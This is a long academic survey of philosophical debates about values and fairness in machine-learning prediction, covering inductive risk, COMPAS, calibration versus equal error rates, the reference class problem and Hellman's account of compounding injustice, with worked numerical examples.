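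The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume raised a more basic problem. Past cases support a prediction only if the world will go on much as before. People believe that it will because it always has, but this uses past experience to justify relying on past experience. Hume concluded that the belief is an instinct. Johnson points out that even if we accept the belief, the future could resemble the past in many ways. All four rules in the table are based on the assumption that the panel will go on deciding as it has, yet their predictions differ.

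### Antony's bias paradox

In *The Importance of Being Partial*, Antony (2022) argues that someone who stuck to the evidence and added nothing would know less than the rest of us. Many people think of objectivity this way, and she calls it "Dragnet objectivity", after a television detective who told witnesses to give him just the facts. The eye receives a flat image, and people see depth only because the visual system makes assumptions about the scene. Children master a language by about age four, though they hear far too little speech to work out its grammar without some inborn guidance. Following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, Antony holds that biases of this kind fill the gap between evidence and knowledge.

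This creates a difficulty she calls the *bias paradox*. From the 1980s, feminist scholars showed that men's dominance of many academic fields had distorted the work done there. Some of them also attacked impartiality as an ideal that nobody can reach. But if nobody can be impartial, it is hard to explain what is wrong with being partial to men. *The bias paradox* argues that anyone who gives up the ideal of pure neutrality faces an apparent choice between pure impartiality and a relativism in which "anything goes". A company could use the same reasoning to defend a prejudiced model, since every model needs some bias.

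Antony answers that whether a bias is good or bad depends on its environment. People tend to assume that members of a category share a hidden nature, which is often a useful shortcut. They accept that "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only a tiny fraction of ticks do, and being wary of all ticks does little harm. The same habit produces prejudice when a few members of an unfamiliar ethnic or religious group do something frightening. An unjust society also makes some damaging generalizations true. Antony thinks it is probably true, for example, that most women value family over career, but partly because women more often have to choose between the two. People who use this generalization to explain why elite universities have few women scientists leave out that pressure and suggest that the preference is simply part of women's nature.

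Antony's answer fits machine learning well in one respect. The method behind GRADE would learn whatever standards or prejudices its panel had, so the method is not what makes a model trained on a prejudiced panel unfair. Her answer works less well for prejudice that a designer puts in by hand. A program that never gave a woman a score above 0.5 would be a bad model even if its training data came from a fair panel. Antony also needs some way to tell a good environment from a bad one, and a learner cannot get that from the environment itself.

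She keeps objectivity as an ideal but redefines it. An inquiry is objective to the extent that the people conducting it have no stake in its outcome, which is why tobacco companies should not pay for research on smoking. By this standard, a company's defense of its own risk scores deserves less trust than a study by people who have no product to sell. But people with no stake can still be unfair. Admissions officers, for example, may gain nothing by rejecting applicants from small colleges and still underrate them.

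### From assumptions to values

Philosophers who want to keep values out of science have long accepted that scientists need assumptions. Under the *value-free ideal*, scientists should choose those assumptions only for epistemic reasons, which aim at truth. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the standard list of epistemic values: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Moral and political values may still influence which questions scientists study, but not which answers they accept. An engineer following the ideal could choose a simple formula because she expected it to predict well, but not because it would please a client.

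Johnson makes two arguments against the ideal. Her argument against demarcation, which she takes from the philosopher Helen Longino, is that no one can separate epistemic values from other values. Kuhn's list of epistemic values includes consistency with accepted theories. Longino contrasts this with novelty, which some feminists prefer because accepted theories have so often helped to keep women down. Their preference clearly has a political motive, and Johnson argues that preferring consistency has one too, because in this setting it protects the status quo. A scientist who picks consistency over novelty therefore needs a further reason, and Johnson expects that reason to involve social values eventually.

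A second version of the argument concerns epistemic values such as simplicity. American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should, and that many still had enough in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. In Johnson's view, the original researchers preferred a simple theory with one kind of patient, and that patient was male because their society treats men as the standard case. Their preference for simplicity therefore led to a dose that reflected a social hierarchy.

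The Ambien case shows that people can mistake a social prejudice for simplicity. It is weaker evidence that the two are inseparable, because researchers corrected the mistake by collecting better evidence about women. Whatever their politics, they had sufficient reason to abandon the simpler theory because it was less accurate.

Johnson's other argument is from inductive risk. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". Johnson compares two programs that detect human shapes. Accuracy of 75 percent would be tolerable in one that switches on office lights but not in one that stops a self-driving car. The philosopher Heather Douglas adds that scientists must consider how much weight other people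 give their word. Johnson thinks this applies even more to programs, since one program can affect far more people than one scientist.

A little arithmetic shows where the value judgment enters. Suppose a department thinks that overlooking a strong applicant is *c* times as bad as giving a weak one an unnecessary full review. If an applicant is strong with probability *p*, skipping the review has an expected cost of *pc*, and doing it has an expected cost of 1−*p*. The department should review the file when *pc* is greater than 1−*p*, which means when

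p > 1/(1+c)

The cutoff is 50 percent if *c* is 1 and 10 percent if *c* is 9. Past files can help estimate *p*, but they contain no information about what *c* should be.

Defenders of the value-free ideal reply that scientists should report only probabilities and leave the decisions to others. On this view, a developer would supply *p* and the department would choose *c*. The guide to COMPAS fits this view, since it treats the score as an assessment that officials then interpret and act on. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that 0.3 is the right figure, and could be wrong about that too. His critics answer that having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis. Johnson leaves this dispute open, but points out that most programs in use go on to classify people, and that risk scores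 influence judges even when they are meant only as advice.

The reply therefore applies only to a program's reporting of well-founded probabilities, which may involve no judgment about the harm of errors. An institution that acts on those probabilities must make that judgment.

### What the recidivism debate shows

Johnson thinks both arguments apply to the dispute over COMPAS. Calibration, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates are all reasonable goals, but they conflict, as Kuhn's epistemic values sometimes do, and she thinks the right choice among them depends on the setting. People who prioritize false positive rates are also arguing from inductive risk, because they think wrongly labeling a Black defendant dangerous does so much harm that officials should require stronger evidence first. Johnson cites the philosopher Clinton Castro, who observes that Black people already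 bear unusually heavy burdens in the American justice system. Defenders of the programs also appeal to risk, since they expect judges to make more biased decisions without them.

This is good evidence that choosing a fairness test is a moral decision, but it doesn't show that estimating someone's risk is one. Two people could agree that a defendant has a 40 percent chance of a new arrest and still disagree about whether to detain him.

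Johnson's example of a deliberate value choice is a method by the statisticians James Johndrow and Kristian Lum that adjusts the data so that predicted risks have the same distribution for Black and white defendants. They chose this standard because arrest records are a poor and racially skewed measure of crime, and they left policymakers and ethicists to judge the choice. Johnson approves of their openness but doubts that the standard suits every pair of groups. Men commit more crimes than women, so giving both the same distribution of scores would probably be a mistake.

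In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Biddle (2020) looks for values in the whole process of building a tool that predicts reoffending. He finds that developers have to weigh risks when they frame the problem, choose data, balance accuracy against ease of explanation, adopt a conception of fairness, design the output and decide how much to disclose. Northpointe made several such choices for COMPAS, including its three risk bands and its secrecy, and other choices could have affected defendants differently. Biddle's account is more concrete than Johnson's, but it doesn't establish her claim about inference itself, because most of the choices he lists come before a program starts to learn or after it has finished.

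Other writers take the theorems to show that an unbiased program is impossible. Berk and colleagues conclude that no tool can satisfy every kind of fairness at once, except in trivial cases. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that the problem lies in prediction itself. Race neutrality is impossible, in her view, because prediction relies on the past, so in a racially unequal society any method will "project the inequalities of the past into the future". She thinks this is as true of a judge's hunches as of a computer program. Johnson concludes that since programs cannot be value-free, nobody can reasonably demand that they be.

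None of these three claims rules out a program that is unbiased in some sense. The theorems rule out an unbiased program only if being unbiased requires passing all the tests, and people who think fairness requires passing only one will not accept that. Mayson's claim holds for any program that predicts unequal outcomes with some accuracy, but whether such a program is biased or accurately reflects the effects of someone else's bias depends on what "biased" means. Johnson's conclusion is about values, and a program can depend on values without treating any group worse. The pessimists are right that no program will satisfy everyone who uses the word "unbiased".

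### Sterkenburg's reply

In *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), Sterkenburg agrees with Johnson that developers cannot avoid value judgments but thinks she reaches that conclusion too quickly. He divides a learning algorithm into assumptions about a particular subject and a general rule for learning from data, and finds epistemic reasons for both.

His simplest example of an assumption comes from chemistry. A chemist examines one sample of a salt and concludes that other samples will have the same crystal form. One sample would be weak evidence by itself, but she also believes that every crystalline substance has one characteristic form. This is a belief about crystals rather than a value, and it lets her generalize from a single sample.

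Engineers use factual knowledge in the same way. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues built a neural network, a formula with many adjustable weights, to read handwritten zip code digits on American mail. They designed it so that a pattern-detector useful in one part of an image would also operate in the others, and small shifts in a digit's position would matter little. Both design choices reflect how handwriting works.

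For the general rule, Sterkenburg considers *empirical risk minimization*, which means choosing, from a set of candidate formulas, the one with the fewest errors on the training data. Suppose the past and future cases are independent draws from the same source. If there are *k* candidates, the chosen formula's true error rate will be within *ε* of the best candidate's, with a probability of at least 1−*δ*, as long as the number of training cases *n* satisfies

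n ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2k/δ)

With 1,000 candidates, about 8,500 cases are enough to come within five percentage points of the best candidate with 95 percent probability. With a million candidates, the formula gives about 14,000. Developers therefore have an epistemic reason to keep the set of candidates small. They also have an epistemic reason to choose the candidate with the fewest errors, since they would have no such guarantee if they chose the one with the most.

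The guarantee is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because it only compares the chosen formula with the other candidates. If all 1,000 are bad, the program will reliably find one of the least bad. For this reason, Sterkenburg argues in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) that simplicity is justified only relative to the candidates a developer has already chosen. The mathematics doesn't identify the right candidates, so developers need knowledge of the subject to choose them.

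Sterkenburg therefore objects to treating every assumption as a value. He also denies that Hume's problem creates a role for moral values. If Hume was right that nothing can ultimately justify learning from experience, then moral values can't justify it either. Johnson suggests that people have to stop giving reasons at some point, and that where to stop is a practical choice. Sterkenburg answers that this assumes developers make such a choice.

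His third objection is that Longino's argument depends on the political setting in which scientists choose their theories. But statisticians developed general learning rules as part of theoretical work on accurate prediction, and an engineer in any setting can appeal to the same reasons for using them.

Sterkenburg makes a similar reply to the philosopher Ravit Dotan, who argues from the no-free-lunch theorems. She holds that accuracy cannot be used to choose between hypotheses without further assumptions, that other epistemic values would need a justification that doesn't rely on accuracy, and that non-epistemic values are the natural candidates for guiding the choice. Sterkenburg points out that factual beliefs about the subject can guide it too. A developer adopts those beliefs because she expects them to make the predictions more accurate.

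He still finds non-epistemic judgments in every real system. LeCun's team wanted their network to misread as few digits as possible, but their training method couldn't work directly with a count of errors. So they minimized the squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct answers, which was easier to compute. They also had to choose random starting values for the weights. Knowledge about digits informed some of these decisions but didn't determine any of them. Theorists also assume that data are drawn independently from a single source, partly because this makes the mathematics manageable.

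Sterkenburg also doubts that anyone can fully separate the learning step from the choices around it. The measure of error is part of the goal, but it also affects what the program learns. He mentions inductive risk only briefly and notes that philosophers generally consider it the strongest argument for values in science. His reply therefore mainly weakens the argument against demarcation, and does not refute the point that anyone who turns a probability into a decision must weigh the harm of errors.

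### Do values bring prejudice with them?

A predictor can need assumptions without needing moral values. In the admissions example, a developer has to favor one of the four rules. She might choose "at least two strengths" because the faculty told her that they count strengths. That reason is factual, and the panel's next decisions could prove it wrong. If she chose the rule because it was quick to program, her reason would be non-epistemic but hardly moral. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such practical reasons belong with ethical and social values. Someone will have to make a moral judgment once an institution uses the predictions to decide who gets an interview or goes to jail, but because of the stakes, not because of underdetermination.

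Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, argues that even the assumption that the future will resemble the past has an ethical side when a model predicts people. Geneticists can safely assume that genes will go on working as they have, but people think about their past and try to change, and a program that predicts their future from their past leaves less room for that. This is a stronger objection to some uses of prediction than to prediction itself, since an accurate forecast need not be used to limit anyone's choices. But it does apply to models of a panel, because a model trained on earlier decisions would go on underrating small colleges even if the faculty decided this year to stop doing so.

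Moral values don't entail social bias either. A department that sets *c* at 9 for every applicant has made a moral judgment, but it hasn't treated anyone worse because of their group. If it set *c* at 9 for men and 1 for women, it would overlook more strong women than strong men, and without a good justification that would be social bias. Social bias can also arise without a moral judgment by the developer, since a developer who cared only about accuracy could reproduce a panel's prejudice without sharing it. Another developer might correct for the prejudice because she thinks it is unjust, and her values would then make the model less biased.

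In *Algorithmic neutrality*, Phillips-Brown (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about search engines, which he thinks can't be neutral but can still be biased in different ways. The practical problem is then to decide which values are acceptable in a given model. According to *Demarcating value demarcation in ML*, the value-free ideal is "dead and buried" in machine learning, although philosophers of science still debate it. The paper rejects the assumption, common among engineers, that any value may shape a model as long as the model performs well, because a model can score well on technical measures and still be wrong for the people who live with its decisions.

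## The view that a calibrated predictor is unbiased

The conflict between calibration and equal error rates is a moral dilemma only if fairness requires both. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fairness doesn't require both. He lists eleven statistical tests proposed as requirements of fairness, and describes a predictor that he considers perfectly fair although it fails all but one, calibration within groups. If he is right, the unequal error rates of COMPAS do not by themselves show that the program was biased.

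Hedden is concerned with one kind of unfairness, treating individuals unfairly because they belong to a certain group. In his view, a predictor isn't unfair just because a court puts its fair predictions to bad use, or because its accurate predictions reflect an unjust society. He thinks calibration may be necessary for fairness, but he doesn't think it is enough.

### People, coins and rooms

People disagree about which features real predictors can fairly use, so Hedden invents a case that avoids the problem. Forty people each receive a weighted coin at random and then go at random to room A or room B. Each coin has a label giving its true chance of landing heads, and the predictor uses that number as the person's risk score. It predicts heads if the number is above 0.5 and tails if below. It does not use the room assignments, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

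| Room | Number of coins | Chance of heads | Prediction | Land heads | Land tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.75 | Heads | 9 | 3 |
| A | 8 | 0.125 | Tails | 1 | 7 |
| B | 10 | 0.6 | Heads | 6 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 0.4 | Tails | 4 | 6 |

We assume in the table that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, so the scores are calibrated in both rooms. The base rates are also equal, since 10 of the 20 coins in each room land heads. But the predictor wrongly predicts heads for 3 of the 10 people in room A whose coins land tails, and for 4 of the 10 in room B, so its false positive rates are 30 and 40 percent. Each row of the next table shows two numbers for one of the ten other tests, which the predictor would pass only if the two numbers were equal.

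| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of "heads" predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of "tails" predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
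| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Poor data about one group cannot explain the unequal error rates here, because the labels give the true chances and nobody could have better data.

Hedden argues that the example would still be fair if something depended on the predictions. He says we could add prizes and penalties for each prediction, and still nobody would be worse off because of their room. He also thinks that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. In 1995 the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a Washington club when a woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Many people would object to her assumption that he was staff as well as to her request.

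The example only shows that calibration isn't ruled out, so Hedden needs a separate reason to think it matters. He argues that if scores are not calibrated, the same score is different evidence about members of different groups. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, explains the harm this could do. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80 percent chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60 percent for Black defendants, and judges who don't know this detain everyone with an 8. A Black defendant with that score then has a 40 percent chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 20 percent for a white defendant. The effect is the same as if the judges had accurate scores and openly detained Black defendants at 6 and white defendants at 8. Long considers using different thresholds like this a clear case of unjustified unequal treatment.

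### Clear and borderline cases

Room B has more errors because its coins are harder to predict. A coin with a 60 percent chance of heads often lands tails, while one with a 12.5 percent chance of heads rarely lands heads. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) calls this problem *infra-marginality*. How officials treat marginal cases, the people close to the cutoff, shows what standard the officials apply. Error rates also include people far from the cutoff, so two groups held to the same standard can have different error rates because one has more clear cases.

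Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and usually apply one cutoff to everybody. The right cutoff depends on costs and benefits, as it does for reviewing applications. Detention is worthwhile when a defendant's risk is greater than the cost of detention divided by the value of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the cutoff is 50 percent. A different cutoff for one group would mean detaining some people whose risk doesn't justify detention or releasing some whose risk does. This assumes the costs are the same for everyone, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different cutoffs may be justified when costs differ.

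Accurate estimates may require information about group membership. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than 50 percent of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60 percent of the time. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A court that used these scores without considering sex would detain some women who were less dangerous than men it released. Wisconsin uses separate risk assessment tools for men and women for this reason. If a program could not be calibrated while ignoring sex and race, Hedden would be inclined to keep calibration, although many people think a fair program must ignore sex and race.

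### Long's case against equal false positive rates

Long argues from an example in which a teacher grades two sections of a course by the same rubric. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, and in both sections, 80 percent of the papers that get a B deserve it.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
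| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, gets a B for a paper that deserves an A. He complains that being in section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about his section, because in section 1 the teacher would have read the same paper by the same rubric and given it the same B. Filbert therefore has no reason to prefer section 1, and the unequal error rates don't give him grounds to call the procedure unfair.

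The reply is convincing, but it doesn't depend on calibration. The table implies that 18 of the 20 As given in section 1 are right, compared with only 6 of the 10 in section 2. An employer would have reason to trust an A from section 1 more, so the grades as a whole are not calibrated. Filbert has no complaint against the grading because the teacher ignored which section he was in. The same rubric can misgrade 10 percent of A papers in one section and 40 percent in the other only if, apart from luck, a larger share of the A papers in section 2 look like B papers, which is another case of infra-marginality.

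Long also points out that equalizing false positive rates can hurt the group it is supposed to protect. With a calibrated score, equal rates require a higher cutoff for the group with the higher base rate. If officials used such cutoffs to give money to people at high risk of rearrest, Black defendants would need a higher score than white defendants to receive it. Long allows that different cutoffs may be right when errors do more harm to one group, as needless detention may do to Black defendants. That reason depends on the harm and would apply even if base rates were equal.

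Filbert's paper would have been the same in either course section, but a Black defendant might have had a different education, job and arrest record if he had been white. Long compares him with a white defendant who has the same record. This is a reasonable test of the court's procedure, but it leaves out how he got that record, which matters to people who think predictions can perpetuate injustice.

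### Putting the fault in the right place

Hedden accepts that unjust records are a problem, but he doesn't think we always have to solve it by changing the predictor. He compares prediction to a charge for driving in a city at rush hour. The charge reduces traffic but takes a larger share of a poor driver's income. The city would do better to charge everyone and lower poor people's taxes than to exempt poor drivers. Similarly, governments could leave unequal risk scores unchanged and respond to them by reforming criminal justice, paying reparations or using different cutoffs.

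Hedden admits that these remedies are often politically impossible, and that the companies that build predictors have no power to enact them. In some such cases, he thinks there is good reason to change or abandon a fair predictor because of its consequences. He and his critics may therefore want to change the same program, although he would not call it biased.

Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, also separates the two stages and argues that each raises its own question of fairness. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) argues that predictive models must meet standards of justice as well as accuracy, that these standards are separate from those for decisions, and that engineers are responsible for meeting them. Someone could therefore accept Hedden's division and still require more of a predictor than calibration.

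### People are not coins

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes a paper she wrote with three colleagues. She accepts Hedden's argument but doubts that it matters for machine learning. Someone can learn a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times, without looking at any other coin, but a program that predicts whether a person will repay a loan has to learn from other people. Hertweck concludes that the ten tests Hedden rejects could still be necessary for such programs.

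In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher replies by changing the example slightly. Suppose a factory makes the coins in batches, all coins in a batch have the same chance of landing heads, and each coin's label comes from past tosses of other coins in its batch. The predictions now depend on data about other coins, but they are as fair to the two rooms as before. Hedden has a version with people instead of coins. If we take well-calibrated predictions of reoffending and randomly assign the people to two rooms, the predictions may fail all ten tests between the rooms, but they don't treat anyone worse because of their room.

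These replies show that learning from other people's data doesn't make the ten tests necessary. The comparison with coins is still weak, though. Coins from one batch are all alike, so the batch's record gives the true chance for each coin, but applicants with the same grades from the same college can differ greatly. The room a coin is in also has no effect on it, whereas race and sex affect people's schooling, work and contact with the police. Hedden acknowledges this second difference and accepts that failing a test may be evidence of unfairness in a real case. He needs only one fair predictor that fails the tests to show that fairness doesn't always require passing them.

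### Which group counts?

Defenders of calibration often say that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for every group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that each person belongs to many groups. In her example, a program gives everyone in eight equal-sized groups a score of 8, which should mean an 80 percent risk. The table shows the share of each group that turns out positive.

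| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined, but not by sex. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has an 80 percent risk if we go by her race or her age, 67.5 percent by her sex, and 70 percent by all three. Statistics about different groups give different probabilities for the same person, and we need some further reason to choose one of them. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. We can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if race is the right group to use for her. Hu finds that defenders of calibration assume this without arguing for it.

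Developers cannot avoid the problem by calibrating scores for every possible group. One such group is everyone who scored 0.8 and turned out negative, and a score of 0.8 is miscalibrated for that group. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for all groups of this kind.

Developers can calibrate scores for many groups at once, including overlapping ones such as young white women. This is called *multicalibration*. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that for any collection of large groups, some predictor is as close to calibrated in every group as its developers require. The predictor need be only slightly more complex than a description of the groups, and it may be only slightly less useful than one without this protection. In Hu's example, adding sex and its combinations with race and age to the list would bring Emily's score close to 0.7.

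Hu replies that multicalibration helps only insofar as it comes closer to solving the reference class problem. Another fact about Emily, such as a disability, could change the estimate again. This is a good objection to the claim that calibrated scores mean the same thing for every individual. But defenders could claim only that the scores are not systematically too high or too low for any group on a published list. Multicalibration can support that claim, although someone has to choose the list and very small groups may not qualify.

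A defender could also argue that calibration protects people from unfairness due to their group membership, which is the kind that concerns Hedden. Hu answers that a program which combines many features doesn't treat Emily specifically as a woman or as a white person. If her score is wrong, a statistic about women cannot show that it is wrong because she is a woman. Hu accepts that if scores are miscalibrated within groups, some people with the same score must have different risks. A failed test therefore shows that the scores are faulty, but not who suffered from the fault or why.

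### Does miscalibration wrong anyone?

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that we don't expect calibration in ordinary hiring. In his example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a position. Past discrimination has kept women from getting the necessary experience, so only 20 of the women are qualified, compared with 180 of the men. The hiring committee correctly judges 90 percent of qualified applicants and 90 percent of unqualified ones, among both men and women.

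| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 84% | 27% |

Researchers often test for discrimination with an audit study, sending employers identical applications under men's and women's names. Such a study would find no bias in this committee, because changing an applicant's sex would never change the result. Yet the verdict "qualified" is right for 84 percent of the men who receive it and only 27 percent of the women. To close that gap, the committee would have to favor men over women with equally good applications. Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that this would make hiring fairer, and he finds no relevant difference between hiring and sentencing. He concludes that neither requires calibration when its absence reflects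 different base rates.

He also argues that Long's reasoning counts against calibration. An unqualified man has a 10 percent chance of being wrongly judged qualified, and he would have the same chance if he were a woman. If Filbert has no complaint because changing sections would make no difference to him, this man has no complaint either.

Hedden can partly answer Lippert-Rasmussen's objection. The committee's verdicts fail the test of equal positive predictive values, but he already rejects that test because the coin predictor fails it too. He defends only the calibration of risk scores. A committee that could see each applicant's experience might estimate probabilities that were calibrated for both sexes, even if its final verdicts were not equally reliable. But if only the verdict is available, making it equally reliable for both sexes requires taking sex into account. The objection then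 holds, and it matters for models of human judgment because many panels record only a yes or no.

In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2021) argue that whether a lack of calibration is unfair depends on whether it leaves one group worse off. They imagine Ann and Bob choosing films with a program that estimates how likely they are to enjoy each one. A film they enjoy is worth 1, a film they dislike −1, and not watching 0. A film someone has a probability *p* of enjoying is therefore worth 2*p*−1 on average, so it makes sense to watch when *p* is above 0.5. The program's scores are calibrated for women but not for men. Bob trusts them, so he watches some films he will probably dislike and skips others he would probably enjoy. Loi and Heitz consider this discrimination against men.

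Equal error rates would not necessarily protect Bob. Suppose men and women are misled into watching films equally often, but men have a 10 percent chance of enjoying those films and women have a 40 percent chance. A man then loses 0.8 on average from each mistake, and a woman only 0.2.

In the second case, a judge uses ratings of high or low risk to decide who gets parole. Loi and Heitz assume that the decisions harm only prisoners who are kept in prison but would not reoffend. If the judge keeps the same share of harmless men and harmless women in prison, neither sex is worse off on average, even if "high risk" means a different probability of reoffending for each. The ratings are not calibrated, but nobody suffers discrimination by Loi and Heitz's definition.

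This second conclusion depends on measuring harm by group averages. If men reoffend more often, equal error rates generally require a lower cutoff for women. The judge would then keep some women in prison while releasing more dangerous men. Long would say those women have a complaint, whatever the averages are. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that counting harm differently could lead to a different requirement.

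Fleisher gives a simpler case in which miscalibration seems to wrong nobody. A city must decide which houses to treat for lead paint, which is more common in Black-owned homes. Because missing a house with lead paint would be much worse than treating a safe one, the city's program gives every house the top score of 10. A 10 therefore means a higher risk for Black homeowners than for white ones, but every house gets treated, so nobody has reason to complain. A defender of calibration could reply that this 10 is an instruction to treat the house, not an estimate of risk. This defender can keep calibration as a standard for predictions, but has conceded that a fair system can produce miscalibrated scores.

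### Why calibration is not enough

A very crude predictor can also be calibrated. In one version of Hedden's example, the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in room A has a 10 percent chance of landing heads and each coin in room B a 30 percent chance. The only calibrated scores are 0.1 for everyone in room A and 0.3 for everyone in room B. This may be the best anyone can do without labels, but a program that ignored available labels and scored people by room would also be calibrated.

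The same method works for any two groups. If the base rates are 50 percent in group A and 25 percent in group B, a program can give everyone in A a score of 0.5 and everyone in B a score of 0.25. These scores are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish between members of the same group. With a cutoff of 0.4, the program flags everyone in A and nobody in B, so the false positive rate is 100 percent in A and zero in B.

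Banks have used a similar method to discriminate. In *redlining*, which is now illegal in the United States, they refused loans to people in certain neighborhoods. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that a bank could estimate risk from an applicant's neighborhood alone and ignore income and credit history. If Black and white residents of the same neighborhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated by race. The bank can still use them to turn away reliable Black borrowers who live in high-risk areas. A careless developer could produce the same result by leaving out useful information.

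The looser kind of calibration that applies to COMPAS does not require a score to equal the risk. A program can meet it even by scoring everyone at 1 minus their true risk, which gives the safest people the highest scores.

Defenders of calibration therefore also require accuracy. Long holds that people can object to a calibrated procedure if it exposes them to a higher risk of error than necessary. Corbett-Davies and Goel treat calibration as a by-product of good risk estimates and think fairness comes from treating people with similar risks alike. The redlining bank would fail both standards because it ignored information that would have identified reliable borrowers. In other cases it is harder to say how much information a developer must collect, since collecting more can cost money and intrude on people's privacy. Accuracy also does not help if the labels come from a prejudiced panel.

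## The view that fairness must correct for historical injustice

A prediction can be accurate because of an earlier injustice. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, imagines Aliyah, who lacks skills that employers want because she went to a bad school, which was bad because the state divided money unjustly between neighborhoods. A model that predicts she would do poorly in a skilled job may be right, and may have no statistical bias or prejudice in its labels. But if an employer rejects her because of the prediction, she loses the job as a result of the same injustice that deprived her of a good education. On this view, a model that is accurate about an unjust society isn't neutral, because it adds to the harm that past wrongs have already done to people.

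### Compounding injustice

Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes two ways injustice gets into data. Sometimes it makes the data wrong, as when managers give women lower ratings than men for equally good work. This is label bias, and better measurement reduces it. In other cases the data are accurate, but injustice has made people poorer, sicker or less skilled than they would otherwise have been. Better measurement does not undo that harm, and may help a model detect more of it.

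Hellman says people *compound* an injustice when they act on it, or on its direct effects, and so make the harm worse or carry it into another part of the victim's life. Her clearest case is Amy, whose partner has abused her. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices by risk will charge Amy more, and the abuse will cost her money too. Aliyah's case is less direct, because the employer cares only about her skills, not why she lacks them. Hellman thinks the employer still compounds the injustice, since it chose which skills to look for and how much weight to give them.

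In her third case, Darnell earns little because employers discriminated against him. A lender knows that judging applicants by salary disadvantages Black people, so it uses machine learning to find other predictors of repayment. The program picks credit history, health and marital status. Discrimination may have affected all three. Low pay can lead to a poor credit history, the stress of discrimination harms health, and men with low salaries are less likely to be married. Dropping one affected feature may therefore achieve little. Hellman hopes that developers can find predictors that injustice has affected less, but they would have to make this an explicit goal.

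Hellman claims only that compounding an injustice is a reason against an action, and other reasons can outweigh it. For example, it is permissible to leave an abusive partner even if he was once a victim of abuse. In hiring, the reason may help only applicants whose skills are just below their competitors'. Hellman thinks it is strong enough that the insurer should charge Amy the ordinary price. An insurer that did this alone would lose customers to its rivals, so a law that binds all insurers may be necessary. She cites a count of 42 American states that restrict insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence in some way.

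The idea is older than machine learning. Hellman (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, finds it in a 1969 case where a federal appeals court prohibited a seniority system that kept Black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs. The idea is hard to refute with examples about invented groups, such as the people in Hedden's two rooms. Nobody had wronged them before they received their coins, so the example cannot show whether an earlier wrong matters.

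### Error rates as a warning

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hellman argues that equally reliable scores help officials decide what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns what officials do. Suppose a juror is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill. She should find John liable if Bill sues him. With that same belief, she should acquit him if the state prosecutes him for a crime, because convicting an innocent person is much worse than letting a guilty one go.

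A court would discriminate if it required proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants but only a better-than-even chance of guilt for Black defendants. Hellman suggests looking for such a double standard in the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as if the program's designers worried more about missing a dangerous person when the defendant was Black, and more about wrongly flagging a harmless one when the defendant was white.

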